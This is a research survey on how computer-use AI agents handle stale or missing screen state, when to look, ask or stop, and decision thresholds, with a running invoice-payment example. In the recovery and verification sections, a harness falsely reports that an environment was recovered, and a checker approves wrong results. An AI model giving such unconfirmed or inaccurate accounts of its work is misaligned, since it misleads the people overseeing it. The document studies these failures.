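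Cropping the remembered screenshots to the area around the relevant action raised the success rate to 25.8%. The full method, which also selected memories for the current subtask and supplied examples of recovering from mistakes, reached 27.2%. It made all three kinds of failure less common than they were without memory. Since the method adds several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The success rates are also low, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, the results suggest that an agent should save the few details it will need, such as the card's full name and last four digits, instead of every screenshot.

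### When the screen changes while the agent thinks

Even the latest screenshot is remembered state by the time the agent clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable average for other agents or software, but they show that the delay can be long enough for a page to reload or a dialog to open.

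Su and colleagues estimated how often this matters by recording the screen continuously during 100 OSWorld tasks. With the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash and the benchmark's usual fixed pauses, 17.4% of steps involved a stale action and 9.6% involved a screenshot taken too early. These rates are substantial for a benchmark in which the screen mostly changes only when the agent acts.

Chen and Wang ran the same small tasks under three conditions to separate bad decisions from bad timing. In the *paused* condition, the interface waits while the agent thinks. In *replay*, the agent sees the interface change, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts. In the *live* condition, the action has to be right when the application receives it.

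In one task, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in the paused and replay conditions but failed every time in the live one, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted 4. When the target was a moving balloon, the agent met the deadline but clicked where the balloon had been, and success again fell from 100% to 0%.

An agent that learns of a change before it clicks can keep its planned action, restart its reasoning from a new screenshot, or update only the detail that changed, such as the click position. Chen and Wang compared these options, running 100 trials of each.

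| What changes while Qwen3.8-27B is thinking | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once and stays there | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| A login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Restarting can turn a success into a failure because it gives the screen more time to change. Restarting added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. But the researchers wrote the updates for these tasks, and a general agent would need a way to identify which detail to replace.

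An update is also safe only if the original decision still holds. In a task where a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, the agent had to reconsider what to do, and a better click position would not have helped. When paying an invoice, the agent can click the Pay button's new position if a banner has pushed it down the page, but it should decide again if the total or the selected card has changed, even though this takes longer.

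### A check just before the click

Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a program that watches the screen while the agent works. Just before a click, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters receives the screenshot that the agent used, the current screen with the click position marked, and a close-up of the target area from each. It answers a fixed set of questions:

- Is the same element still in the same place?
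- Is a new window or menu covering it?
- Has its text or position changed in a way that matters?
- Has a new dialog appeared?

If the model estimates at least an 80% chance of a problem, NightWatch discards the click and the agent decides again from the current screen. Each check takes about a quarter of a second. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt.

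NightWatch also interrupts the agent's reasoning when something important changes, and it takes the next screenshot as soon as the page is ready. When the researchers removed only the check, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9% on 49 web tasks with changing pages, and the success rate fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. The effect on success is less certain than the effect on clicks because the number of tasks is small.

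On OSWorld, the complete program cut the share of stale steps from 17.4% to 8.3%. It discarded a click only about once in every 33 tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from better-timed screenshots. Task success barely changed (68.0% with NightWatch, 66.3% without), so preventing stale steps mainly saved time.

Xu tested a simpler check that directly compares images of the area around the click and the rest of the screen, as well as the list of open windows. It took less than a tenth of a second and caught the change in all 180 trials where Xu deliberately altered the screen, with no false alarms.

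Ordinary web pages are harder because much of what changes on them is unrelated to the click. When Su and colleagues tried Xu's method on the changing web pages, the agent's success rate was 33.3%, compared with 39.5% without any check. The method couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong, so it sometimes rejected good clicks. Image comparison will therefore probably work better on a mostly static payment form than on a live dashboard.

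Neither method can detect a change that doesn't alter the screen. Xu's check caught almost none of the alterations to a web page that left its image identical. If a colleague pays the Northwind invoice from another computer and the agent's page doesn't refresh, the Pay button will still be in the right place and uncovered, so both checks would allow the click. The agent has to reload the list or, where it has access, read the underlying records to find out whether the invoice is still unpaid.

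### After the agent has acted on a mistake

Relying on an inference would be less risky if agents could reliably undo their mistakes. Bang, Park and colleagues tested whether they can in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), using desktop tasks from OSWorld and a similar benchmark for Windows. They took successful runs and had the model deliberately take a wrong action partway through. The agent then had a limited number of steps to restore the earlier state.

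The test covers hidden state as well as the screen. An agent succeeds only if the screen closely matches the earlier one and the remaining actions from the original run then complete the task. If the agent reopened the right document but left a setting changed, the screen might match and the remaining actions still fail.

Without instructions to recover, agents rarely restored the earlier state. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0% of cases when it had up to two steps, and in 6.4% when it had up to ten. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 17.9% and 5.2%. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, never exceeded 2%. The stronger models probably did worse with more steps because they carried on with the task and moved further from the state they were supposed to restore.

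These figures understate how often agents could correct a mistake without returning to an exact earlier state. Nobody had told them to return to one, and an agent that fixed the error and finished by a different route would still count as failing. Most of the test's mistakes were one action long, so it also doesn't measure how well agents would correct a longer series of errors.

Telling agents to go back and showing them the target screen raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, so the models had some ability to recover that they didn't use without prompting. Even with this help, none reliably restored the earlier state.

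Adding recovery had mixed effects on full tasks. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 38.8% to 41.6%, but these gains are small relative to the variation between runs. Completion rates fell for two models that were poor at recovery, from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A failed attempt to undo a mistake can leave the agent further from its goal than the mistake did.

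It can also leave the agent with a false belief. In one case, the agent was supposed to return to an open font menu, but a terminal window ended up covering the document. The agent then scrolled to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open. The program running the agent had added a message that the environment had been recovered, without confirming it. Such a program should instead have the agent take a new screenshot and check the facts its next step depends on.

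All of these experiments used software that could be returned to an earlier state. A mistaken payment may not be reversible, and closing the payment page would bring back the previous screen without returning the money.

### Conditions for relying on an inference

The evidence best supports relying on inferred state when it is recent, tied to the right object, unlikely to have been changed by someone else, and easy to correct if wrong. The table applies these conditions to the Northwind task.

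| The agent infers that | Because | Can it rely on this? |
|---|---|---|
| The clipboard holds the invoice number | It copied the number one step ago | Yes, if nobody else is using the computer. The pasted text will show any mistake before the agent submits it. |
| The saved card is the company's | It read the card's details page a minute ago | Usually, if its notes identify the card and the form still shows the same one. |
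| The 3 March invoice is unpaid | The list showed it as unpaid ten minutes ago | No. A colleague may have paid it since, so the agent should reload the list. |
| The first click on Pay failed | The form looks the same as before | No. The form would look the same after a successful payment, so the agent should check the payment history. |

How recently an agent must have checked a fact depends on what could have changed it. The name on a company card will probably be the same an hour later, while a login code may expire in seconds. An agent should therefore record when it last checked a fact and what might have changed it since, including its own actions.

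Meeting one condition also doesn't always make up for failing another. A recent observation is useless if it is of the wrong invoice, and a mistake being easy to correct helps only if the agent notices it in time. An agent that pastes the wrong number into a visible field can easily notice and undo the mistake until it sends the number to a supplier, so it should compare the field with the invoice before it clicks Send.

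## Looking for the missing information before acting

When an agent cannot rely on an inference, it can often look the fact up. It should start with quick checks that change nothing, and try slower or riskier ones only if those don't answer the question. A sensible order is to wait and take another screenshot, zoom in, scroll, open a menu, open a details page, search, and then read the underlying file or record. The agent can skip any step that couldn't answer its question. For instance, zooming in on the Northwind payment form won't reveal a second invoice.

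### Waiting and zooming

Waiting takes only time and lets the agent see what a page shows once it has loaded, but it is hard to know how long to wait. Su and colleagues point out that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. If the pause is too short, the agent observes the screen too early, and during a long pause it may miss a message that appears and vanishes.

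A page can pause partway through loading, so a still screen may still be loading. NightWatch therefore uses its small model to predict whether the screen will stay still. The researchers trained the model on recordings, labelling a moment as settled only if the screen then stayed unchanged for a set time. On OSWorld, NightWatch spent 113.1 seconds per task outside the agent's reasoning, compared with 179.8 seconds for a version that only waited for the pixels to stay still.

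If the page never refreshes itself, the agent has to reload it, which can clear a half-completed form.

Zooming can make small text legible, but it takes extra steps. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), RegionFocus increased the number of steps by 19.74% and the overhead of an average run by 66.8%. Other systems zoom more selectively. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) takes a second, closer look only when the element it has selected is small, while the model in *GUI-Eyes* (2026) first tries to find the target and then decides whether to crop or zoom, and where. A close-up can also mislead by leaving out context, for example by showing an amount without the supplier's name at the start of the row.

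### Scrolling to what is off-screen

Scrolling reveals the rest of a page or list, but agents often don't try it. *Chart the Invisible* tested seven agents on 218 single steps from 55 Android apps, giving each agent a screenshot and a description of the element to find. The agents chose the right action 90.1% of the time when the element was visible, but only 42.9% of the time when they had to swipe to reach it. In 83.7% of the swipe failures, they clicked a wrong element that was visible instead. They succeeded on 25.3% of sideways swipes and 57.4% of vertical ones.

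The paper's remedy is Hagasu, a 9-billion-parameter model that finds the parts of a screen that scroll. The researchers fine-tuned it on 540 screenshots in which people had marked every scrollable region. At each step, Hagasu draws numbered boxes around the regions it finds, and a sentence added to the agent's prompt explains the boxes. The agent still decides whether to swipe. On test screens, Hagasu found 78.5% of the scrollable regions, and 68.5% of its boxes were correct.

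Three agents then attempted 18 phone tasks, three times each, with and without the boxes.

| Agent's model | Success without Hagasu | Success with Hagasu | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.4% | 88.9% | 86 s → 130 s |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.1% | 88.9% | 89 s → 122 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.0% | 70.4% | 97 s → 168 s |

The average rose from 64.8% to 82.7%. All 18 tasks required a swipe, so the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. In a separate test on recorded steps, across nine models, the boxes raised the share of swipes that agents recognised as swipes from 46.0% to 53.9% but lowered the equivalent share for clicks from 95.2% to 93.5%. Boxes drawn by people did no better than Hagasu's, at 52.6% for swipes, so agents often failed to swipe even when the screenshot showed them where they could.

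The boxes can also lead an agent to the wrong place. In one task, the agent had to find a Korean rail pass in a travel app. Hagasu marked a sideways-scrolling row of passes but not the page around it. The agent swiped to the end of the row, kept swiping with no effect, and finished without finding the pass. Scrolling down the page would have revealed a "View more" link to the full list. When a scroll changes nothing, the agent should try another region or another way of looking for the information.

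The agent also needs evidence that it has reached the end of a list, such as a total that matches the number of rows it has seen. Some lists load more rows only after a delay, and others continue on a second page.

### Menus, details pages and search

Opening a menu shows commands and settings, and a details page often gives the full names and dates that a list cuts short. The main risk is that the agent clicks a control that triggers an action when it only meant to see more. Accessibility data can reduce this risk because it may show whether a control is a button or a menu and whether it is already expanded.

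*Tactile* describes a tool that supplies agents with this information. It takes controls from the accessibility data where it can, uses text recognition where labels are missing, and falls back on the image for elements such as drawing canvases and video timelines. With Tactile, OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac desktop tasks within 100 steps, up from 41.1%. The gain was larger in applications with useful accessibility data (45.2% to 55.3%) than in the rest (27.8% to 33.3%). These figures measure completion of whole tasks, and Tactile also changes how the agent clicks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better information about the screen.

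A structured view can list too many elements. In one recorded task, the Zoom meeting app's interface had 468 elements while a date picker was open. Tactile shortens such lists before the model receives them, which may remove an element that matters later.

Search can find a record that would take many screens of scrolling to reach, but an empty result is weak evidence that the record doesn't exist. The search may cover only one folder, a filter may still be on, or the supplier's name may be spelled differently. The agent should check the filters and try at least one other term before concluding that there is no second invoice.

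### Reading the saved file or record

A spreadsheet can show the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a number that someone typed. The agent could click the cell to find out, but reading the saved file is more direct. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around this idea. Its main model works with files, databases and page structure through code. It passes a job to a second, screen-based agent only when the job can't be done that way, which happened in 28 of the 108 long desktop tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark.

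The table compares three ways of running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on those tasks.

| How the agent worked | Tasks fully completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and clicks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Shell commands only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |

StateAct also cost about $7.80 per task, against $72 for the screenshot agent. The middle row shows that an agent still needs the screen, although that version also lacked StateAct's helper agents and final check. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, StateAct's advantage almost disappeared (78.4% against 77.3%). Yang and colleagues suggest that small misreadings add up over hundreds of steps, so a more exact source of information helps most on long tasks.

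Stored data helps little when the result is visual, such as the layout of a slide, and it doesn't contain what only the user knows. StateAct completed none of the tasks that required a person's involvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using screenshots, each completed 16.7% of them. Yang and colleagues note that their system never asks the user for input.

StateAct checks the result at the end by reading the stored data again. A separate agent receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the first agent's account of what it did. It has to find the real output, and its file-editing tools are blocked. In one case, the first agent tried to import 14 calendar events. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the checker found only 8 in the calendar and sent the work back.

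This check catches missing or misplaced results much better than wrong ones. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Yang and colleagues judged that 14 of those 68 had faults in where or how the agent saved its work, which the check should have caught. Most of the others contained a wrong value or came from a misread instruction, and the checker tended to read the same source the same way the agent had. If an agent paid the wrong Northwind invoice, such a checker could find the payment in the accounts, see a March date, and approve it.

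### Looking before the first action and after each one

An agent can also look for missing information routinely, whether or not the model notices a gap. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from the openJiuwen team at Huawei, describes such an agent. Running Claude Opus 5, it scored 93.5% on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model.

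The system treats looks as a separate kind of action. Listing the open windows, capturing one of them and zooming in don't count towards the limit of 100 actions per task, so the agent has no reason to save on them. Further looks happen at fixed points:

- Before the first action, a preliminary pass records the installed software, open windows and files, and checks whether the things the task names exist. It can declare the task impossible only if it supplies findings and a reason.
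- After each successful click or keystroke in a named window, the program waits 0.8 seconds and returns a new image of that window.
- After saving, the agent can read values and formatting from the file on disk.

When the researchers removed the preliminary pass, the agent solved 47 of 50 tasks instead of all 50. It still recognised all 14 impossible tasks. Two of the three failures occurred because the agent lacked conventions that the pass would have supplied, for example that "the current directory" meant the one in the open terminal. In the third, the agent declared a possible task impossible.

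Removing the automatic image, along with two related checks, mostly made the agent less efficient. On 26 image-editing tasks, it asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. It completed one fewer task, but for an unrelated reason. With one run of each version, the experiment shows that routine images make checking cheaper, but not whether they prevent mistakes.

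### More than one screenshot per action

Each of these ways of looking captures a single moment, so an agent can miss facts that appear only between captures. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a page that rotates through five customer reviews. An agent can't count the reviews containing the word "excellent" from any single screenshot. Similarly, a "Payment sent" message on the accounts page could disappear before the next screenshot.

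One system checks the screen about three times a second and gives the agent up to five extra images per step when something has changed. It also transcribes speech. At each step, the agent's model writes a short description of what is new, and this description stays in its history after the program discards the images. On 100 browser tasks with moving or spoken content, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 38% to 82% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 21% to 69%.

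The extra images account for only part of this. The system also rearranges the agent's input and adds a list of the page's elements and a written history. These changes alone produced 19 of Claude's 44 points. Having the model describe what it saw added another 18. On 50 silent tasks where nothing moved, the system captured seven extra images, yet Claude's score rose from 43 to 50.

The extra images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score. It scored 36% with ordinary screenshots, 45% with the full system and 57% with everything except the extra images. Su and colleagues also tested the system on 49 tasks without sound, leaving out the list of page elements so that every method had the same input. In that test, their larger agent scored 37.4% with the system, slightly below its 39.5% with ordinary screenshots.

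A developer should therefore try written notes and an element list first, and test whether extra images help the particular model. More images also slow the agent down, and Li and Shi found that their system tended to lower scores in browser games, where speed matters. An agent may also need facts that recording the screen would not capture, such as execution logs or its own permissions, which *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts as part of the state relevant to a task.

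### When looking changes something

Some actions that seem to only show information also change something, so they don't count as looking. Opening an email can mark it as read and send the sender a receipt, and previewing an order may reserve stock that another customer wanted.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice when reading can reduce their chance of success. In each text puzzle, the agent may read some records, travel back in time and, usually, make one change, but it cannot change any fact it has already read. In one puzzle, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van. The agent can go back and load the head itself, unless it has already looked at a photo showing that the head stayed behind. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

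In the 30 puzzles with a harmful record of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the record in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. The first three understood the rule, since they played almost perfectly when reading was harmless and rarely expected a blocked change to work.

A general reminder that reading can make some changes impossible prevented between a third and a half of these mistakes. Placing the same reminder beside every record cut the rates to between 1% and 6%, even without identifying the harmful record. The models still read the records they needed. Time-travel scenarios are very different from office software, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will send an unwanted read receipt. But the result suggests placing warnings beside the controls they apply to, such as a note beside each unread message that opening it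 will notify the sender.

Looking can also expose private data. A screenshot of a customer's page may include a home address and medical notes when the agent needed only an order number, and the whole image then goes to the model and perhaps into a log. The agent should choose the narrowest view that shows what it needs. Reading the data beneath the interface can expose far more than the user meant to share, so the agent should do it only within the access the user has knowingly granted for the task.

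A check described as "read-only" may still be able to change data. In the openJiuwen system, the model has a command shell during the preliminary pass and is told not to change anything with it, but the program doesn't prevent it from doing so. Where the data matters, the operating system or application should enforce the restriction.

### When to end the search

A search needs a stated question and a limit. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both to judge whether another agent has completed its task. The system turns the task into a list of requirements and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. It then keeps choosing checks for the unknown ones until it has settled them or reached its limit. The other agent's report that it saved a file can suggest where to look, but the system marks the requirement as met only when an observation of the file or screen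 confirms it. If an essential requirement is still unknown at the end and none is unmet, the system gives no verdict.

On phone tasks from AndroidWorld, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, VeriCUA reached a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. A single-pass judge using the same model decided every case and was right in 78.4%. VeriCUA's accuracy was higher partly because it could skip the hard cases. But even when Sun and colleagues counted every missing verdict as a "fail", its accuracy was 90.5%, and it wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for the single-pass judge.

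An agent can follow the same procedure with its list of preconditions before acting. After eight looks in a row, the openJiuwen system reminds the agent that it has not acted, and it limits the preliminary pass to 20 model calls. It also advises a change of approach when the same action has failed in the same way three times, and refuses to repeat the action after six such failures. The researchers did not test other values, so these limits are starting points for a developer to adjust.

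The agent can finish looking before it reaches the limit if it knows whether each precondition holds, or if nothing it could still check would change what it does next. It then acts if the preconditions hold. If it still needs permission or doesn't know what the user wants, it asks. If neither the software nor the user can supply the missing fact and a mistake would be serious, it stops.

### Looking into the Northwind payment

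Suppose the agent works through these looks before paying the invoice.

| Look | What the agent finds | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and take a new screenshot | The page has loaded and shows one Northwind invoice | What is further down the list |
| Zoom in on the card's name | The same few letters, now sharper | Whose card it is |
| Scroll to the end of the list | A second invoice, dated 24 February and due on 26 March | Which invoice the user means |
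| Open the menu beside the card | A link to the card's details | Whose card it is |
| Open the card's details page | The card belongs to the company | Nothing about the card |
| Search the payment history for "Northwind" | No payment for either invoice | Payments that have not reached the accounts |
| Read the accounting record, if the user has allowed it | Both invoices are unpaid | The same |

The agent could have skipped the zoom, because the form itself had cut off the name and zooming in would not have shown the rest. It might also skip the last row, since the record would add little to a payment history it has just reloaded. But the record is worth reading if the payment history is out of date.

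By looking, the agent has learned whose card it is and what the list contains, but not which invoice the user means. The payment history might offer a clue. For example, if the user labelled an earlier payment "January invoice" and that invoice was issued in January and due in February, the 3 March invoice would be the likelier one. But the agent still wouldn't know for certain which invoice the user meant today, or have their approval.

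If the user chooses an invoice and the agent clicks Pay, it may then have to check the payment history. If the payment isn't listed, it may have failed or still be processing. The agent can wait and reload the page a limited number of times. If the payment still doesn't appear, the agent should not click Pay again and should tell the user that it can't confirm the payment.

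## Choosing between acting, looking, asking and stopping

After looking, the agent often has a likely answer it can't confirm. For example, it may think the user means the Northwind invoice of 3 March. Whether it should pay that invoice depends on how likely it is to be the right one, how bad a wrong payment would be, and how much trouble asking would cause.

### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the inferred state is right, which here means that the user wants the 3 March invoice paid. A right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and a question costs c. Stopping counts as zero, so G and L measure how much better or worse off the user is than if the agent had handed the task back. Assume for now that the user answers correctly and that the agent then does the right thing. The expected values are:

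- Act: pG − (1 − p)L
- Ask: G − c
- Stop: 0

Acting beats asking when pG − (1 − p)L > G − c, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(G + L) < c, or p > 1 − c/(G + L).

The left side of the first inequality is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the sum of the loss L and the missed gain G. The agent should act without asking only if that product is smaller than the penalty for asking.

Acting beats stopping when pG > (1 − p)L, or

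p > L/(G + L).

When G > c, asking is better than stopping, and the threshold for acting rather than asking is higher than the threshold for acting rather than stopping. The second threshold therefore matters only when the agent can't ask.

For the Northwind payment, suppose we measure gains and losses in minutes of the user's time. Paying the right invoice saves 10 minutes, sorting out a wrong payment with the supplier takes 90, and answering a question takes 2. With G = 10, L = 90 and c = 2, the agent should pay without asking only if p is above 0.98. If its only alternative is to stop, it should pay only if p is above 0.90.

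| Chance that the agent has the right invoice | Value of paying | Value of asking | Best if the user can answer | Best if the user can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −20 | 8 | Ask | Stop |
| 0.95 | 5 | 8 | Ask | Pay, if permitted |
| 0.99 | 9 | 8 | Pay, if permitted | Pay, if permitted |

Suppose the agent only prepares a draft payment, which the user can delete in 3 minutes. With L = 3, the thresholds fall to about 0.85 and 0.23. An agent that is 90% sure should prepare the draft without asking, but should not make the payment.

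### Looking first, and users who don't reply

A look is worth taking before a question if it is likely enough to make the question unnecessary. Suppose a look costs k and has a probability s of settling the matter, and that the agent asks if it doesn't. The expected value is

sG + (1 − s)(G − c) − k = G − c + sc − k,

which beats asking straight away when sc > k, or s > k/c. If a look costs 0.5 and a question costs 2, the look pays if it has more than a 25% chance of settling the matter. Searching old payments for a label might qualify. Zooming in on the card's cut-off name would not.

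When looking takes little effort, the agent also needs to be more confident in an inference before acting on it. If a look is certain to settle the matter and subtracts only 0.5 from the value of the outcome, looking first is worth 9.5 overall, so paying without looking makes sense only if p exceeds 0.995.

The user may not reply. If the user replies with probability r and the agent stops when there is no reply, asking is worth rG − c. It beats stopping when r > c/G, which is 0.2 with these numbers. Acting beats asking when

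p > (L + rG − c)/(G + L).

This threshold is 0.98 when the user always replies and 0.93 when they reply half the time. An agent that followed only this threshold would take more risks with an absent user's money than with a prompt replier's. It therefore needs a separate rule about permission.

### The origin of the thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

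Horvitz gave a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user wants the service and when they don't. The expected value of each option is then a straight-line function of the probability that the user wants the service, and the threshold is where the two lines cross. If doing nothing is worth zero, the threshold is L/(G + L), the same as the one between acting and stopping. Asking adds a third line and usually creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

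With the Northwind values, LookOut's thresholds would be 0.2 and about 0.98. Below 0.2 it should stay silent, because asking someone who doesn't want an appointment gains nothing and still carries a penalty of 2. The Northwind agent has no range in which it should stay silent, because the user asked for a payment. If the 3 March invoice is probably the wrong one, the agent can ask, and the user's answer will identify the right one.

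The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be more certain before acting. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds directly. Horvitz describes the design but does not measure whether these thresholds left users better off.

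Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the argument in *Proactive Service Agents* to any number of options whose values form straight lines when plotted against p. The best option at each p is the one with the highest line, and it can change only where two lines cross. They also warn that a fixed probability threshold can be wrong when anything besides the probability varies, such as the quality of the proposed action or the harm it could do.

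### Calculating the value of a question

A single p is too simple when the user could want many different things or when a question might only partly settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published in January, have a language model estimate what each possible question is worth:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected value on those probabilities.
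3. For each question, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and finds the best action again.
4. The average improvement is the value of information. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, or acts if none does.

In the Northwind example with p = 0.95, paying at once is worth 5 and paying after an answer is worth 10, so the value of information is 5. The agent should ask, because this is more than the 2 it loses by asking. At p = 0.99 the value of information falls to 1, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

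Dong and colleagues tested the policy on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding because they tried many settings of the alternatives, such as different confidence thresholds, and kept the best for each condition. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the animal and medical tasks, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

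| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its reward | Reward with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The reward below zero in the last row suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. In the two guessing tasks, the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

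The policy also treats every action as final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that the user corrects the agent afterwards. Its method, REVOIR, counts a correction as information the agent gains by acting. The agent asks only if asking is worth more than acting now and perhaps acting again after a correction.

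This lowers the threshold for the draft payment. Suppose that the user always notices a wrong draft, that correcting it reduces the payoff by 3, and that the agent then prepares the right one. Acting first is worth G − 3(1 − p) and asking is worth G − 2, so acting is better whenever p exceeds one third, compared with 0.85 without the correction. The lower threshold doesn't apply to a payment that the agent can't undo.

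REVOIR did well in two sets of tests with simulated users. In household tasks where the agent had to discover preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of them when given examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method using Llama-3.1-8B that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers than when its first answer was final.

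More reasoning did not replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, raising its reasoning effort above "low" led to very few clarification requests and only limited, uneven gains in correctness. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer without considering whether it needed to ask.

Both policies look only one question ahead, so they can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the Northwind agent doesn't know which invoice the user means or whose card it is, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. If it asks only about the invoice, it still has a 50% chance of using the wrong card, so it would stop anyway and the question appears worthless. The same is true if it asks only about the card. But asking both questions carries a penalty of 4 and leads to a payment worth 10. An agent should therefore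 also consider the value of asking several questions together.

### CATWAY: pricing different kinds of mistake

An instruction can be unsuitable for reasons other than ambiguity. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) considers clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe instructions to robots. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and the operator sets a penalty for each combination of instruction type and response.

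| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each case and chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and p is the probability that it is clear, executing has a lower expected cost than asking when 20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), which means p must be above 18/19, or about 0.95. The threshold is 5/6 if the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, and 2/3 if it is either clear or impossible. So an agent that is 90% sure an instruction is clear should execute it if it might otherwise be ambiguous, but ask if it might be unsafe.

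To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions combines the answers. Derner tested CATWAY without refitting on other household instructions, instructions for two new kinds of robot, and TRUST-NAV, an outside collection of navigation instructions. The table gives the average cost per instruction across three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

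| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Model chooses a response directly | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model chooses after being told the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. But it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and on the household test it executed only 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose directly. Simpler rules fitted to the same ten classifications did about as well outside the household tasks. The tests used written instructions and scripted replies to questions, and no robot carried out the decisions.

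Telling the model the costs reduced mistakes, though CATWAY still had a lower average cost in every set. The comparison slightly favours CATWAY because the prompted models had no labelled examples. The main lesson for computer-use agents is to keep the costs outside the model, so that an operator can raise the cost of an unsafe action without refitting the probabilities.

### PROUR: deciding whom or what to consult

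CATWAY decides whether to ask, but a computer-use agent can often find the answer itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice between asking and looking with a method called PROUR. At each step the agent can clarify by asking the user, verify by consulting the software, or act. Verifying counts as looking because it can use only tools that don't change anything.

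To see how often each source is needed, they examined agents handling customer requests in τ-bench, a benchmark set in a shop and an airline. GPT-5.5 labelled the uncertainty at each step, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Of 19,022 steps involving uncertainty, 89.1% concerned world-side information and 10.9% concerned the user's wishes or preferences. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

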